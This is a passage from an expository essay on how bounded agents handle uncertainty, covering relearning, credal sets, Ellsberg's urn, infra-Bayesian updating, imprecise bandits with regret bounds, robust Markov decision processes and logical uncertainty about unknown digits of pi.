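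They compared two kinds of policy network. In a deep ReLU network, each layer's output passes through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves this function out, which greatly restricts what it can compute. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, and their actions followed a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear rule could predict the wave briefly, but predicting it for longer required a rule that kept changing. Making these networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure.

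This is very weak evidence of how either kind of network would do in a rich environment. The agent had no surroundings to learn about and no task beyond the score itself, and it created all the change it had to track. The linear predictor may also have favoured linear policies. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues say unstable training could partly explain the difference between the two kinds. They consider the lack of an environment an advantage, because the test needs no outside data and isolates the learning algorithm. They speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but the experiment doesn't test this.

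### When relearning pays

An agent that maximizes interactivity has to keep learning because its objective rewards the difference that learning makes. Agents in Kumar and colleagues' simulated worlds have to keep learning because the researchers chose worlds that require it. Neither case shows that bounded agents in general should keep relearning.

For an agent that only wants accurate forecasts, relearning is a substitute for memory. The robot on its endless round relearns because it has room for one rate. With room for both rates it would only have to work out which wing it was in. (Someone could call that learning too, since the robot's beliefs still change, but it no longer throws away a rate that it will need again.)

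Relearning also uses computing time. When the robot stays in each wing for 500 doors, tracking reduces its squared error by about 0.15 per door. If the penalty for computing each update is larger than that in the same units, the robot should settle on 0.5 and stop updating. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, proposes an objective that rewards improvements in prediction and penalizes the use of observation, action, computing and memory. Csaky expects agents penalized for frequent updates to look for predictions that need fewer of them, but he presents this as a hypothesis to test.

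Relearning some lessons is also dangerous. A robot that forgets which staircase it fell down may have to fall again to find out, whereas it can relearn how often a door is open after a few bad forecasts.

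## Sets of probabilities as partial models

An agent that keeps relearning still forecasts everything it might see next, even if it does so badly. It could instead use a partial model, such as the earlier example, which covers the fire door only at night. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long represented such models as sets of probability distributions. The hard part is deciding how to update the set when evidence arrives.

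### A hypothesis about every second bit

Suppose the environment sends an endless sequence of bits, and an agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0. It can state this hypothesis as the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 1. One member of the set makes the odd-numbered bits fair coin flips, another makes them all 1, and others make them follow patterns that no program can compute. If the sequence had only two bits, the set would contain every distribution that gives probability $q$ to 00 and $1-q$ to 10, for any $q$ from 0 to 1.

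A Bayesian could put a prior over the members of the set and average them, but the average is a single distribution, so it assigns probabilities to the odd bits too. Kosoy, who uses this kind of example on AXRP, objects that an agent can only work with distributions simple enough for it to compute. If it averages those, it is certain that the odd bits come from some equally simple process, which she calls a "dogmatic belief". The set avoids this commitment because the agent needs only the rule that defines the set and never has to compute each member.

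A set of probability distributions can also express a relation between bits. For example, a set can contain every distribution in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The probability that any single bit is 1 can then be anything from 0 to 1, but the two bits in each pair are certain to match. A list of probability ranges, one for each bit, would lose this information.

Coarse models can also use sets of probabilities. In an earlier example, the robot's attempts to leave the corridor always succeeded in the light and failed 20% of the time in the dark, and a model that ignored the lights used the average failure rate of 10%. The model could instead allow any failure rate from 0 to 20%, which would make it less precise but no longer false. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, describes models like this, which leave the detailed dynamics unspecified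 but still give guarantees about performance in the full environment.

### Lower expectation and the maximin rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi represented a state of belief by a set of permissible probability functions. He held that rational agents often should not treat a single function as the only permissible one, so an agent need not have an exact probability that it has failed to discover. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory on lower previsions, his term for lower expectations.

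A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means that it contains its own limits. The lower expectation of a payoff $f$ is its smallest expected value over the credal set $C$:

$$\underline{\mathbb E}_C[f]=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb E_P[f]$$

Under the maximin rule, an agent picks the action with the highest lower expectation. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which an agent's preferences fit this rule for some set of distributions. Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change which action the agent picks, because the expected value under an average of two distributions is never below the smaller of the two distributions' expected values.

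If the true distribution is in the set, the action chosen by maximin has an expected payoff of at least its lower expectation. This guarantee requires no prior over the set. Maximin ranks actions by their worst expected value, not their worst outcome. For example, a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin known to be fair lands heads has a lower expectation of 50 cents, although it may pay nothing.

### Ellsberg's urn

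Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case for treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays a dollar if it wins. If $p$ is the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the bets compare as follows:

| Bet | Expected value | Lower expectation |
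|---|---|---|
| Red | $1/3$ | 1/3 |
| Black | $p$ | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $1-p$ | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | $2/3$ | 2/3 |

An agent that uses maximin prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Many people have the same preferences. No single distribution is consistent with both, since the first requires red to be more likely than black. Adding yellow to both bets raises their expected values equally, so the second preference requires black to be more likely than red.

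The lower expectation of a sum can exceed the sum of the lower expectations. Suppose two thirds of the balls in an urn are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. A bet that pays 1 on black has a lower expectation of 0, and so does the same bet on yellow, but the two bets together have a lower expectation of 2/3, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. The agent can lose this hedge if it updates by conditioning each distribution in its set separately on what it observes.

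### How learning upsets the plan

Suppose the agent has taken the bet on black or yellow. Someone looks at the ball, says truthfully that it isn't yellow, and offers to exchange the bet for one on red or yellow.

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The probability of red becomes

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+p}$$

which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red now has a lower probability of 1/3 and black one of 0, so the agent accepts the exchange. It would even pay up to 33 cents for it. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid a dollar and the agent would not have minded exchanging them. Whatever it hears about yellow, then, it is willing to end up with the bet it rejected at the start.

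This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent makes a plan and then prefers to do something else after an event that the plan allowed for. An agent that foresees the exchange has a reason to avoid information. Before the draw, it values keeping its bet at 2/3 and the plan to exchange at 1/3, so it would pay up to 33 cents not to hear whether the ball is yellow. On AXRP, Kosoy traces the problem to hedging. A maximin plan balances outcomes across possible futures, but an agent that updates each distribution separately ignores every future except the one it is in.

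Learning can also make a precise belief vague. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the store room is locked, and before the toss, someone the robot knows nothing about guesses the result. The robot then hears whether the guess was right. If it was, the probability that the room is locked equals the probability that the person guessed "locked", which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it was wrong, the range is the same. Either way, the robot's belief goes from exactly one half to complete ignorance, which philosophers call dilation. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider two remedies: changing the update rule and ruling out the credal sets that allow dilation.

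### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Kosoy and Alex Appel changed both the rule and what the agent stores. They set out their theory, infra-Bayesianism, in a series of posts that began with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Each element of the set is now a pair $(m,b)$. The measure $m$ is like a probability distribution, except that its total can differ from 1. The offset $b$ is a fixed amount of value. A pair gives a payoff $f$ the value

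$$\sum_x m(x)f(x)+b$$

and the agent uses the smallest value over all the pairs. A distribution that the agent has not yet updated is a pair with an offset of 0.

Suppose the agent observes an event $L$, and let $g(x)$ be what it would have received in each outcome $x$ that $L$ rules out. Every pair then changes to

$$(m,b)\;\mapsto\;\Big(m\text{ restricted to }L,\;\; b+\sum_{x\notin L}m(x)g(x)\Big)$$

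The measure loses the outcomes that did not happen, and the offset keeps their value.

In the urn, both bets pay a dollar on yellow, so $g=1$ there. After "not yellow", the distribution with a given $p$ becomes a measure of 1/3 on red and $p$ on black, with an offset of $2/3-p$. The bet on red or yellow, which can now win only on red, has the value

$$\tfrac13+\big(\tfrac23-p\big)=1-p$$

and the smallest value this can take is 1/3. The bet on black or yellow has the value $p+(2/3-p)=2/3$ for every $p$. These are the values the bets had before the draw, so the agent keeps its bet.

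The agent can store only the corners of the set, which here are the pairs for $p=0$ and $p=2/3$, instead of a pair for every $p$. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The update sends straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. This considerably reduces what a bounded agent has to store, although a set of distributions over many variables can have very many corners from the start.

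### Normalization and Bayes' rule

The values so far are raw, and the agent can rescale them as a Bayesian rescales probabilities after ruling something out. Let $V(f)$ be the raw lower value of a payoff $f$ on the remaining outcomes, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. The normalized value is

$$\frac{V(f)-V(0)}{V(1)-V(0)}$$

A payoff of 0 everywhere then has the value 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere has the value 1. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of pairs that is normalized in this way and meets a few further technical conditions. Normalization subtracts the same amount from every option's value and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change which option is best. Normalization fails only when $V(1)=V(0)$, which means that no gain on the remaining outcomes would improve the agent's worst case.

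If the set contains a single distribution $P$, the ruled-out outcomes add the same constant $c$ to every value, so $V(f)=\sum_{x\in L}P(x)f(x)+c$. The constant cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\sum_{x\in L}P(x)f(x)}{P(L)}$$

This is the ordinary expected value after updating by Bayes' rule. An agent that knows the urn has 30 balls of each colour gives red a probability of one half after learning that the ball drawn is not yellow, regardless of what the bets would have paid on yellow.

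With a larger set, the payoff on yellow matters. The table gives the value of each bet after "not yellow" when both bets pay the same amount on yellow.

| Payoff on yellow | Red, raw | Black, raw | Red, normalized | Black, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 cents | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An agent can also put an ordinary prior over several infradistributions. When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies the weight of each infradistribution by its value of $V(1)-V(0)$, which takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

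### A bet against a good predictor

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) uses a thought experiment called "Dutch-booking Bayesians" to argue for sets of distributions. There are two yes-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, an imaginary agent that is very good at predicting both the answers and its opponent's bets, picks one question to ask. The opponent may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

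Bob is a Bayesian with a joint distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask. He assumes that his bet has no influence on the real answer. Whichever question he hears, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half, so one of the two bets looks worth at least five cents and he takes it. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His expected result per round is

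$$\tfrac14\times 1.10-\tfrac34\times 1=-0.475$$

Ingrid uses a credal set that contains every joint distribution in which the four combinations are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega picks. For any pair of answers she plans to give, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks the question she would get wrong, so betting has a lower expectation of minus 47.5 cents. Refusing has a lower expectation of 0, so she refuses.

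Gelb calls Bob's situation a Dutch book, but Bob isn't guaranteed to lose, since he wins a quarter of the rounds. An overall loss becomes nearly certain only with repetition. Over 100 independent rounds, his chance of avoiding an overall loss is less than one in a million.

The argument also depends on Bob treating Omega's choice of question as unrelated to his answer. Gelb replies that Bob could drop this assumption only by accepting an odd causal structure, but that structure is a familiar selection effect. An examiner who has seen a student's notes can ask only about the gaps, even though the notes don't change the facts. If a Bayesian gives even 1% probability to "I will be wrong three times out of four", each loss raises the odds of that hypothesis by half and each win halves them. He stops betting when its probability passes about 10%, typically after about 20 rounds and a loss of about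 $9. He can't model a predictor more powerful than himself in detail, but he can learn to stop betting without such a model. An Omega that kept changing its strategy to exploit whatever Bob had learned would be a stronger argument for Ingrid's approach.

Ingrid's refusal to bet also assumes that she has no coin that Omega can't predict. If she had one, and bet yes on heads and no on tails, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. Her expected gain would be five cents under every distribution in her set, so under maximin she should bet. Kosoy and Appel exclude this by having agents follow deterministic policies, arguing that an embedded agent can't assume it has a source of randomness that the rest of the world can't read or influence. That is reasonable for Omega, but if Omega in fact picks its questions at random, Ingrid forgoes the same expected five cents a round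 by refusing to bet.

### Beliefs that depend on goals

Unlike a Bayesian update, an infra-Bayesian update requires the agent's payoffs. As the table for the urn shows, two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs about red and black because they stood to win different amounts on yellow. An infra-Bayesian therefore can't pass its updated set to an agent with other goals the way a Bayesian can pass on its posterior. If its own goals change, it has to redo the update from the original set and its record of the evidence.

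The update also depends on the agent's plan for the branches it did not reach. In an example by Kosoy and Appel, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probability to either.

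Suppose the coin has landed heads. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the offsets are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Its guarantee is 0.5 if it now says "tails" and only 0.25 if it says "heads". If the agent would have said "heads" after tails, the offset for COPY falls to 0. Its guarantee is then 0 if it now says "tails" and still 0.25 if it says "heads". What the agent should say after one result therefore depends on what it would have said after the other.

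A defender can reply, as Kosoy points out, that an agent with an ordinary credal set could choose a complete policy at the start and follow it without updating. The offsets let it reach the same decisions one step at a time. This answers the charge that the method confuses facts with wishes, since the original set contains no payoffs. But the reply assumes that the agent should still follow its earlier plan. Someone who knows that the ball is not yellow may see no reason to care what a yellow ball would have paid. The best argument for caring is that, before the draw, the agent would have paid to keep itself from changing its mind later.

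### How cautious maximin is

A prior over several sets of probabilities removes much of the worry that maximin is far too timid, given that some disaster is always possible. Suppose the robot gives 95% probability to the hypothesis that the fire door is open on 60% of mornings, and 5% to a hypothesis that puts no limits on how often it is open. With the same travel times as before, trying the door takes 4.4 minutes on average under the first hypothesis and eight in the worst case under the second. The weighted total is 4.58 minutes, less than the five minutes the long way takes, so the robot tries the door. It would go the long way only if the second hypothesis had a probability above one sixth. A hypothesis under which every action ends equally badly doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option.

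How much caution remains depends on which sets the agent considers and how wide they are, and the theory leaves both to the agent's designer. Other rules for credal sets are less pessimistic. Levi allowed any option that has the highest expected value under at least one permissible distribution, and Walley favoured a still more permissive rule. In the urn example, a bet on red and a bet on black both pass Levi's test, so his rule permits the common preference for red without requiring it. Bradley compares such rules in a thesis on scientific uncertainty and concludes that decisions of this kind are "inevitably difficult".

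The philosopher Adam Elga argues against imprecise belief using bets offered in sequence, an argument that Chandler examines. Suppose an agent has no idea whether some claim is true. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. An agent that applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both, while an agent with any single probability for the claim accepts at least one. If the maximin agent knows that both bets are coming and chooses a plan for the whole sequence, it takes both. If the second bet comes as a surprise, the agent has already turned down the first and misses the guaranteed $5.

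### The case for a single number

A precise Bayesian can reject the urn preferences. Nothing distinguishes black from yellow, so each has a probability of 1/3, and a bet on black is worth as much as a bet on red. The agent then has no preference that the news could reverse, so it doesn't need offsets.

Defenders of imprecise belief answer that the count of the balls supports a probability of 1/3 for red, but there is no evidence for giving black the same number. Doubts about giving every expectation a number go back at least to George Boole, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes. Levi thought that declining to give a number can reflect a clear judgement of the evidence. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's supplement, he says an exact figure may be "unwarranted and arbitrary". According to *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, some philosophers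 think imprecision can be the only rational response to the evidence.

But a Bayesian can express the difference between knowing the number of black balls and guessing it. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to each of the 61 possible numbers of black balls. If someone draws a black ball and puts it back, the agent's probability that the next ball is black rises from 0.33 to 0.45. If the agent knew that there were exactly 30 black balls, this probability would also start at 0.33 but would not change after the draw.

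The urn example is therefore a weak argument for giving a bounded agent sets of distributions, because its 61 hypotheses fit easily in memory and one of them is true. The odd-numbered bits are a better argument. If the process that generates them is more complex than anything the agent can compute, no prior the agent can use includes the true process. The agent could still treat every odd bit as a fair coin flip, and this might do little harm if nothing in the environment exploits that assumption. But it would lose to someone who already knows the bits and offers it a bet at slightly favourable odds.

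## What an agent with partial models can learn, and what caution costs

An agent whose hypotheses are sets of distributions has to learn which sets to rely on. It may consider many partial hypotheses, some true and some false. The aim is that if the true environment satisfies one of them, the agent eventually does at least as well as the best guarantee that follows from that hypothesis. This is more modest than identifying the true environment, which the agent can't do because none of its hypotheses describes that environment in full.

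### Regret against a guarantee

Suppose that on each visit the robot collects parcels from either the north wing or the south wing. A small parcel is worth 1 point and a large one 10. Each of the robot's hypotheses fixes how often each wing has a parcel but leaves the sizes open. The mix of sizes may change in response to what the robot does. The true rates are 60% of visits for the north wing and 80% for the south. In the worst case every parcel is small, so the true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.6 points a visit in the north and 0.8 in the south.

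Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret for hypotheses of this kind. Let $M(a)$ be the credal set that hypothesis $M$ gives for the outcome of action $a$. An environment $\theta$ is consistent with $M$ if the outcome's distribution belongs to $M(a)$ on every round, whatever has happened before. The regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\Big(T\cdot\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb E_\mu[r]-\mathbb E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big)$$

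where $r$ is the reward. A family of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps this regret below a constant multiple of $T^p$, with $p<1$, for every hypothesis in the family. The average shortfall per round then shrinks to zero.

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, which can be a far higher standard. If every parcel in the north wing is large and every parcel in the south wing is small, a robot earns 6 points a visit by always going north and 0.8 by always going south. Over 1,000 visits, the robot that always goes south has an expected shortfall of zero against the guarantee and 5,200 points against the best policy. The difference has no upper limit, since a large parcel could be worth any amount.

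Adding hypotheses can narrow the difference. Several can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them does about as well as the highest guarantee among the true ones. If the robot also considers the true hypothesis that the north wing has a large parcel on 60% of visits, it has to learn to earn about 6 points a visit to keep its regret low.

The lower standard is useful when an agent can't meet the higher one. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. For example, someone who watches the robot make 20 left or right turns could leave a large parcel at the end of only one of about a million possible routes. The robot can still learn to achieve a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding that parcel.

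### Pessimism within a hypothesis, optimism between them

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an "arm", as on a row of slot machines, and sees the result. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In the adversarial version, the rewards can change arbitrarily over time, but if there are infinitely many arms, the rewards must depend on the arm in some regular way. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set, and the outcome on each round can come from any distribution in the chosen arm's set.

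In one of Kosoy's examples, a program sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents make an unknown but constant expected number of leisure trips, which they divide between the beach and the cinema depending on the weather, the films and the lights. Neither standard version fits, because the lights have infinitely many possible settings and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light gets too long. The program can still learn the total amount of traffic. It can minimize the worst-case waiting time by giving the beach road and the cinema road the same timings, since in the worst case everyone takes the road with the longer wait.

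Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, works as follows:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, find the one with the highest guarantee, and the arm that achieves it.
2. Pull that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. Once the average is informative enough to narrow the range of hypotheses substantially, rule out those that fit it too badly.
4. Return to step 1.

The robot might begin with the hypothesis that the north wing always has a parcel, which guarantees 1 point a visit. It finds parcels there on about 60% of its visits and rules out much higher rates. The highest remaining guarantee is in the south wing, so the robot goes there, finds parcels on about 80% of visits, and stays. The algorithm scores each hypothesis by its worst case, which is pessimistic, and acts on the remaining hypothesis with the highest score, which is optimistic.

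This optimism is safe in the long run. If the robot receives what the most hopeful hypothesis guarantees, acting on that hypothesis does no harm, even if it is false. If the robot receives less, the data count against the hypothesis. In Kosoy's proof, each time the robot narrows its set of hypotheses, the volume of the set shrinks by at least 13%, which limits how often the robot can receive less than the guaranteed amount.

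### What governs the regret

Over $N$ rounds, IUCB's regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2\,C\Big)$$

where the tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the algorithm only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis. Kosoy also proved lower bounds, which show how far any algorithm's bound must depend on some of these parameters.

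| Parameter | Meaning | What any bound proportional to $\sqrt N$ needs |
|---|---|---|
| $D_Z$ | Dimension of the space of hypotheses | At least a factor of $D_Z$ |
| $D_W$ | Number of linear conditions each hypothesis puts on the average outcome | Unknown |
| $R$ | How much small errors in the observed averages can distort the estimate of the hypothesis | At least a factor of $R^{1/3}$ |
| $S$ | Sine of the angle between a hypothesis's conditions and the boundary of the possible outcomes | A factor that grows faster than any power of $1/S$ below one half |
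| $C$ | Range of the rewards | No lower bound given |

The parameter $S$ is the least familiar. Suppose each morning the robot finds the fire door open, shut or sounding an alarm. Under one hypothesis, $P(\text{alarm}) = 0.001\,(P(\text{open}) - 0.5)$. Since probabilities can't be negative, the hypothesis implies that the door is open at least half the time. If the robot finds it shut every morning, the observed frequencies still violate the equation by only 0.0005. IUCB tests the size of this discrepancy, so it needs more than a million mornings to reject the hypothesis, while simply counting how often the door is open would discredit it within two weeks. A better test would fix this example, but Kosoy's lower bound shows that some problems with a small $S$ are hard for every algorithm.

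The same construction shows why Kosoy's hypotheses use equations rather than inequalities. In its limiting case, each hypothesis only constrains the average outcome to one side of a plane in $D$-dimensional space. Regret then grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.8 for 11 dimensions and 0.98 for 101. With an exponent of 1, the agent might never improve.

Regret can also grow much more slowly than $\sqrt N$. If the robot knows that each wing's rate is a multiple of 10%, any hypothesis that leads it to choose the worse wing must be off about that wing's rate by at least ten percentage points. Kosoy proved that in problems with a gap like this, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

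The general bound is known to be loose for ordinary linear bandits, where each arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features and each credal set fixes that expected reward exactly. With $D$ features, the bound on regret is proportional to $D^2\sqrt N$, but an existing algorithm achieves $D\sqrt N$.

### Which families are learnable

Appel and Kosoy allow a hypothesis to assign any closed, convex set of distributions to each action, and ask which families of such hypotheses an agent can learn. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for hypotheses that assign a single distribution to each action. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent may have to accept while learning almost nothing, when the agent chooses how often to take each action to minimize that regret. The coefficient stays large if very similar hypotheses call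 for different actions and the agent can't tell them apart without incurring much regret.

With sets, similarity works in only one direction. If the robot believes that all parcels are small, a hypothesis that leaves parcel sizes open could account for everything the robot expects to see. But a hypothesis that all parcels are small can't account for a large one. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the current belief is from lying inside the hypothesis's set.

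The family is learnable if this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the allowed difference between belief and hypothesis, and the agent can make good enough forecasts. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm can learn the family. The bounds on the speed of learning are less precise. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as the square root of the allowed difference, the best achievable regret is known only to lie between about $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{3/4}$.

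The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than all the money, which is impossible. With a million hypotheses, the total error relative to a true one stays below about 20 with 99% probability, however many rounds the market runs. (The error on each round is a squared Hellinger distance, which is never more than 1.)

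The market also needs a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. Suppose an arm always gives a reward of 0.8, and a bettor relies on the true hypothesis that its average reward is at least 0.7. Odds that imply a reward of 0.9 are consistent with this hypothesis, so the bettor has no reason to correct them. The pessimist profits by betting against these odds until they fall.

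For Kosoy's linear problems, the new method keeps the factors $R$ and $1/S$ but replaces $D_Z^2$ with $D_Z$, which matches the best known dependence on dimension for ordinary linear bandits.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The best-known models of this kind with changing states are robust Markov decision processes. They give each pair of state and action a set of distributions over the next state and reward, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in each set. The earlier corridor model that allowed any failure rate from 0 to 20% is an example.

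Appel and Kosoy observe that most work on learning in these processes assumes that each set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of a central one, and that the agent trains on the central model. These assumptions suit a robot that trains in a good simulator before it enters a building, but not one that has no simulator and must discover the sets while working. Aryal and colleagues add that robust processes usually leave out environments that respond to the agent's policy, as Omega did when it predicted Bob's bets.

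Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one choice, where the action is a policy and the outcome is the record of the episode. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ now the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, their regret is at most about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. This assumes that under at least one permitted behavior of the environment, the expected remaining reward never exceeds 1. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better in the long run. But if we ignore constants and logarithms and put both bounds on the same reward scale, the new bound is smaller only after about $S^7A$ episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions.

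### A cautious agent in practice

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian program on several small problems. They first gave it a single distribution instead of a set. On four two-armed bandits, its choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian, as the theory requires.

In the interval bandit, arm 1 gives a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities on every round, so past results don't reliably predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points a round. A Bayesian who is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1 and may average only 0.3.

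As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would also pull arm 2, since it expects 0.6 points from that arm and 0.5 from the other. The experiment shows that a bad prior can hurt an agent, but not that a Bayesian needs sets to choose well here. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't learn anything. If arm 1 gave 0.7 points and arm 2 gave 0.4 on every round, the agent would keep pulling arm 2 and its ordinary regret would grow by 0.3 points a round forever, but it would still meet its own guarantee.

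A version of Newcomb's problem tested planning against a predictor. A closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains $1. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so again it had nothing to learn. It correctly took only the closed box when the accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when the accuracy was lower.

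In the trap bandit, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a point 70% of the time and which does so 30% of the time. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70% arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table have priors over both, and choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

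| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it, barely helped with the bad prior. Its median regret was 595.2, and a catastrophe occurred in 64.5% of runs.

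The numbers fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, an agent in a risky world loses an average of 9.6 points each time it pulls that arm, which implies that the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once and the misled Bayesian about 64 times. In a safe world, an agent loses 0.4 points each time it pulls the worse arm, which implies that the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose that arm 99 times out of 100.

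With the same figures, a Bayesian that knew which arm had the higher reward would avoid it whenever it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The prior that failed was therefore extreme, since it gave a 1% probability to something true 99% of the time. When only one world in a hundred is risky, the Bayesian's average regret is far below the cautious agent's, even counting the catastrophes. The Bayesian would lose about 600 points on average in a risky world, but this adds only about 6 points to its average regret.

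The cautious agent always plans for the risky world because its designers put the safe and risky worlds into one set. If they had made "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses and used Kosoy's optimistic algorithm, the agent would have started with the safe hypothesis and pulled the higher-reward arm until the evidence counted against that hypothesis. The regret bound allows for the resulting losses in the term that contains the range of rewards, which is about 1,000 points here. An agent can therefore have low regret in Kosoy's sense and still fall into a trap while it learns.

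### What a useful partial hypothesis must contain

Partial hypotheses weaken the realizability assumption but don't remove it, since at least one useful hypothesis still has to be true. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible result. To guarantee more, a hypothesis has to limit everything that could spoil the action. If the robot's hypothesis specifies how often the fire door is open but nothing about what is behind it, a maximin robot has to plan for trolleys there every morning. Its designers can add a limit on trolleys, but they also need limits on wet floors, false alarms and every other hazard. They can safely leave out good luck, such as large parcels.

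It is therefore unclear how much detail such hypotheses let an agent leave out in a realistic environment. Appel and Kosoy say that they may be much easier to specify and learn than full models, and briefly sketch possible uses in household robots, self-driving cars and investment. The experiments are far simpler. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only a few hypotheses and outcomes, in problems where no state carries over between rounds. They also note that the program's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

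Computing time is also an obstacle for a bounded agent. Kosoy's analysis does not account for it, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for robust decision processes is not efficient. In 2025 they left open whether any algorithm could achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$ in those processes with a reasonable amount of computing. The regret bounds are stated in rounds of experience and apply to an agent that can work out what all its hypotheses imply before each choice.

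## Beliefs about consequences not yet computed

An agent that must act before working out what its hypotheses imply needs probabilities for those implications. Suppose the delivery robot has the lift controller's program. On day $n$ the program sends the lift to the top floor if the $2^n$-th digit of pi is odd, and to the basement if it's even. By day 100 the digit's position is a 31-digit number, and the robot can't compute that far in time. The rules of probability don't allow it to treat the two floors as equally likely, although doing so seems sensible.

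### Why the rules demand the answer

If $A$ implies $B$, probability theory requires $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$. Let $A$ be "1 + 1 = 2" and $B$ be "the $2^{100}$th digit of pi is odd". If $B$ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so $A$ implies it and an agent must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If $B$ is false, the agent must give it probability 0. A probability of one half breaks the rules either way. Only a logically omniscient agent, one that knows every consequence of what it accepts, can follow them.

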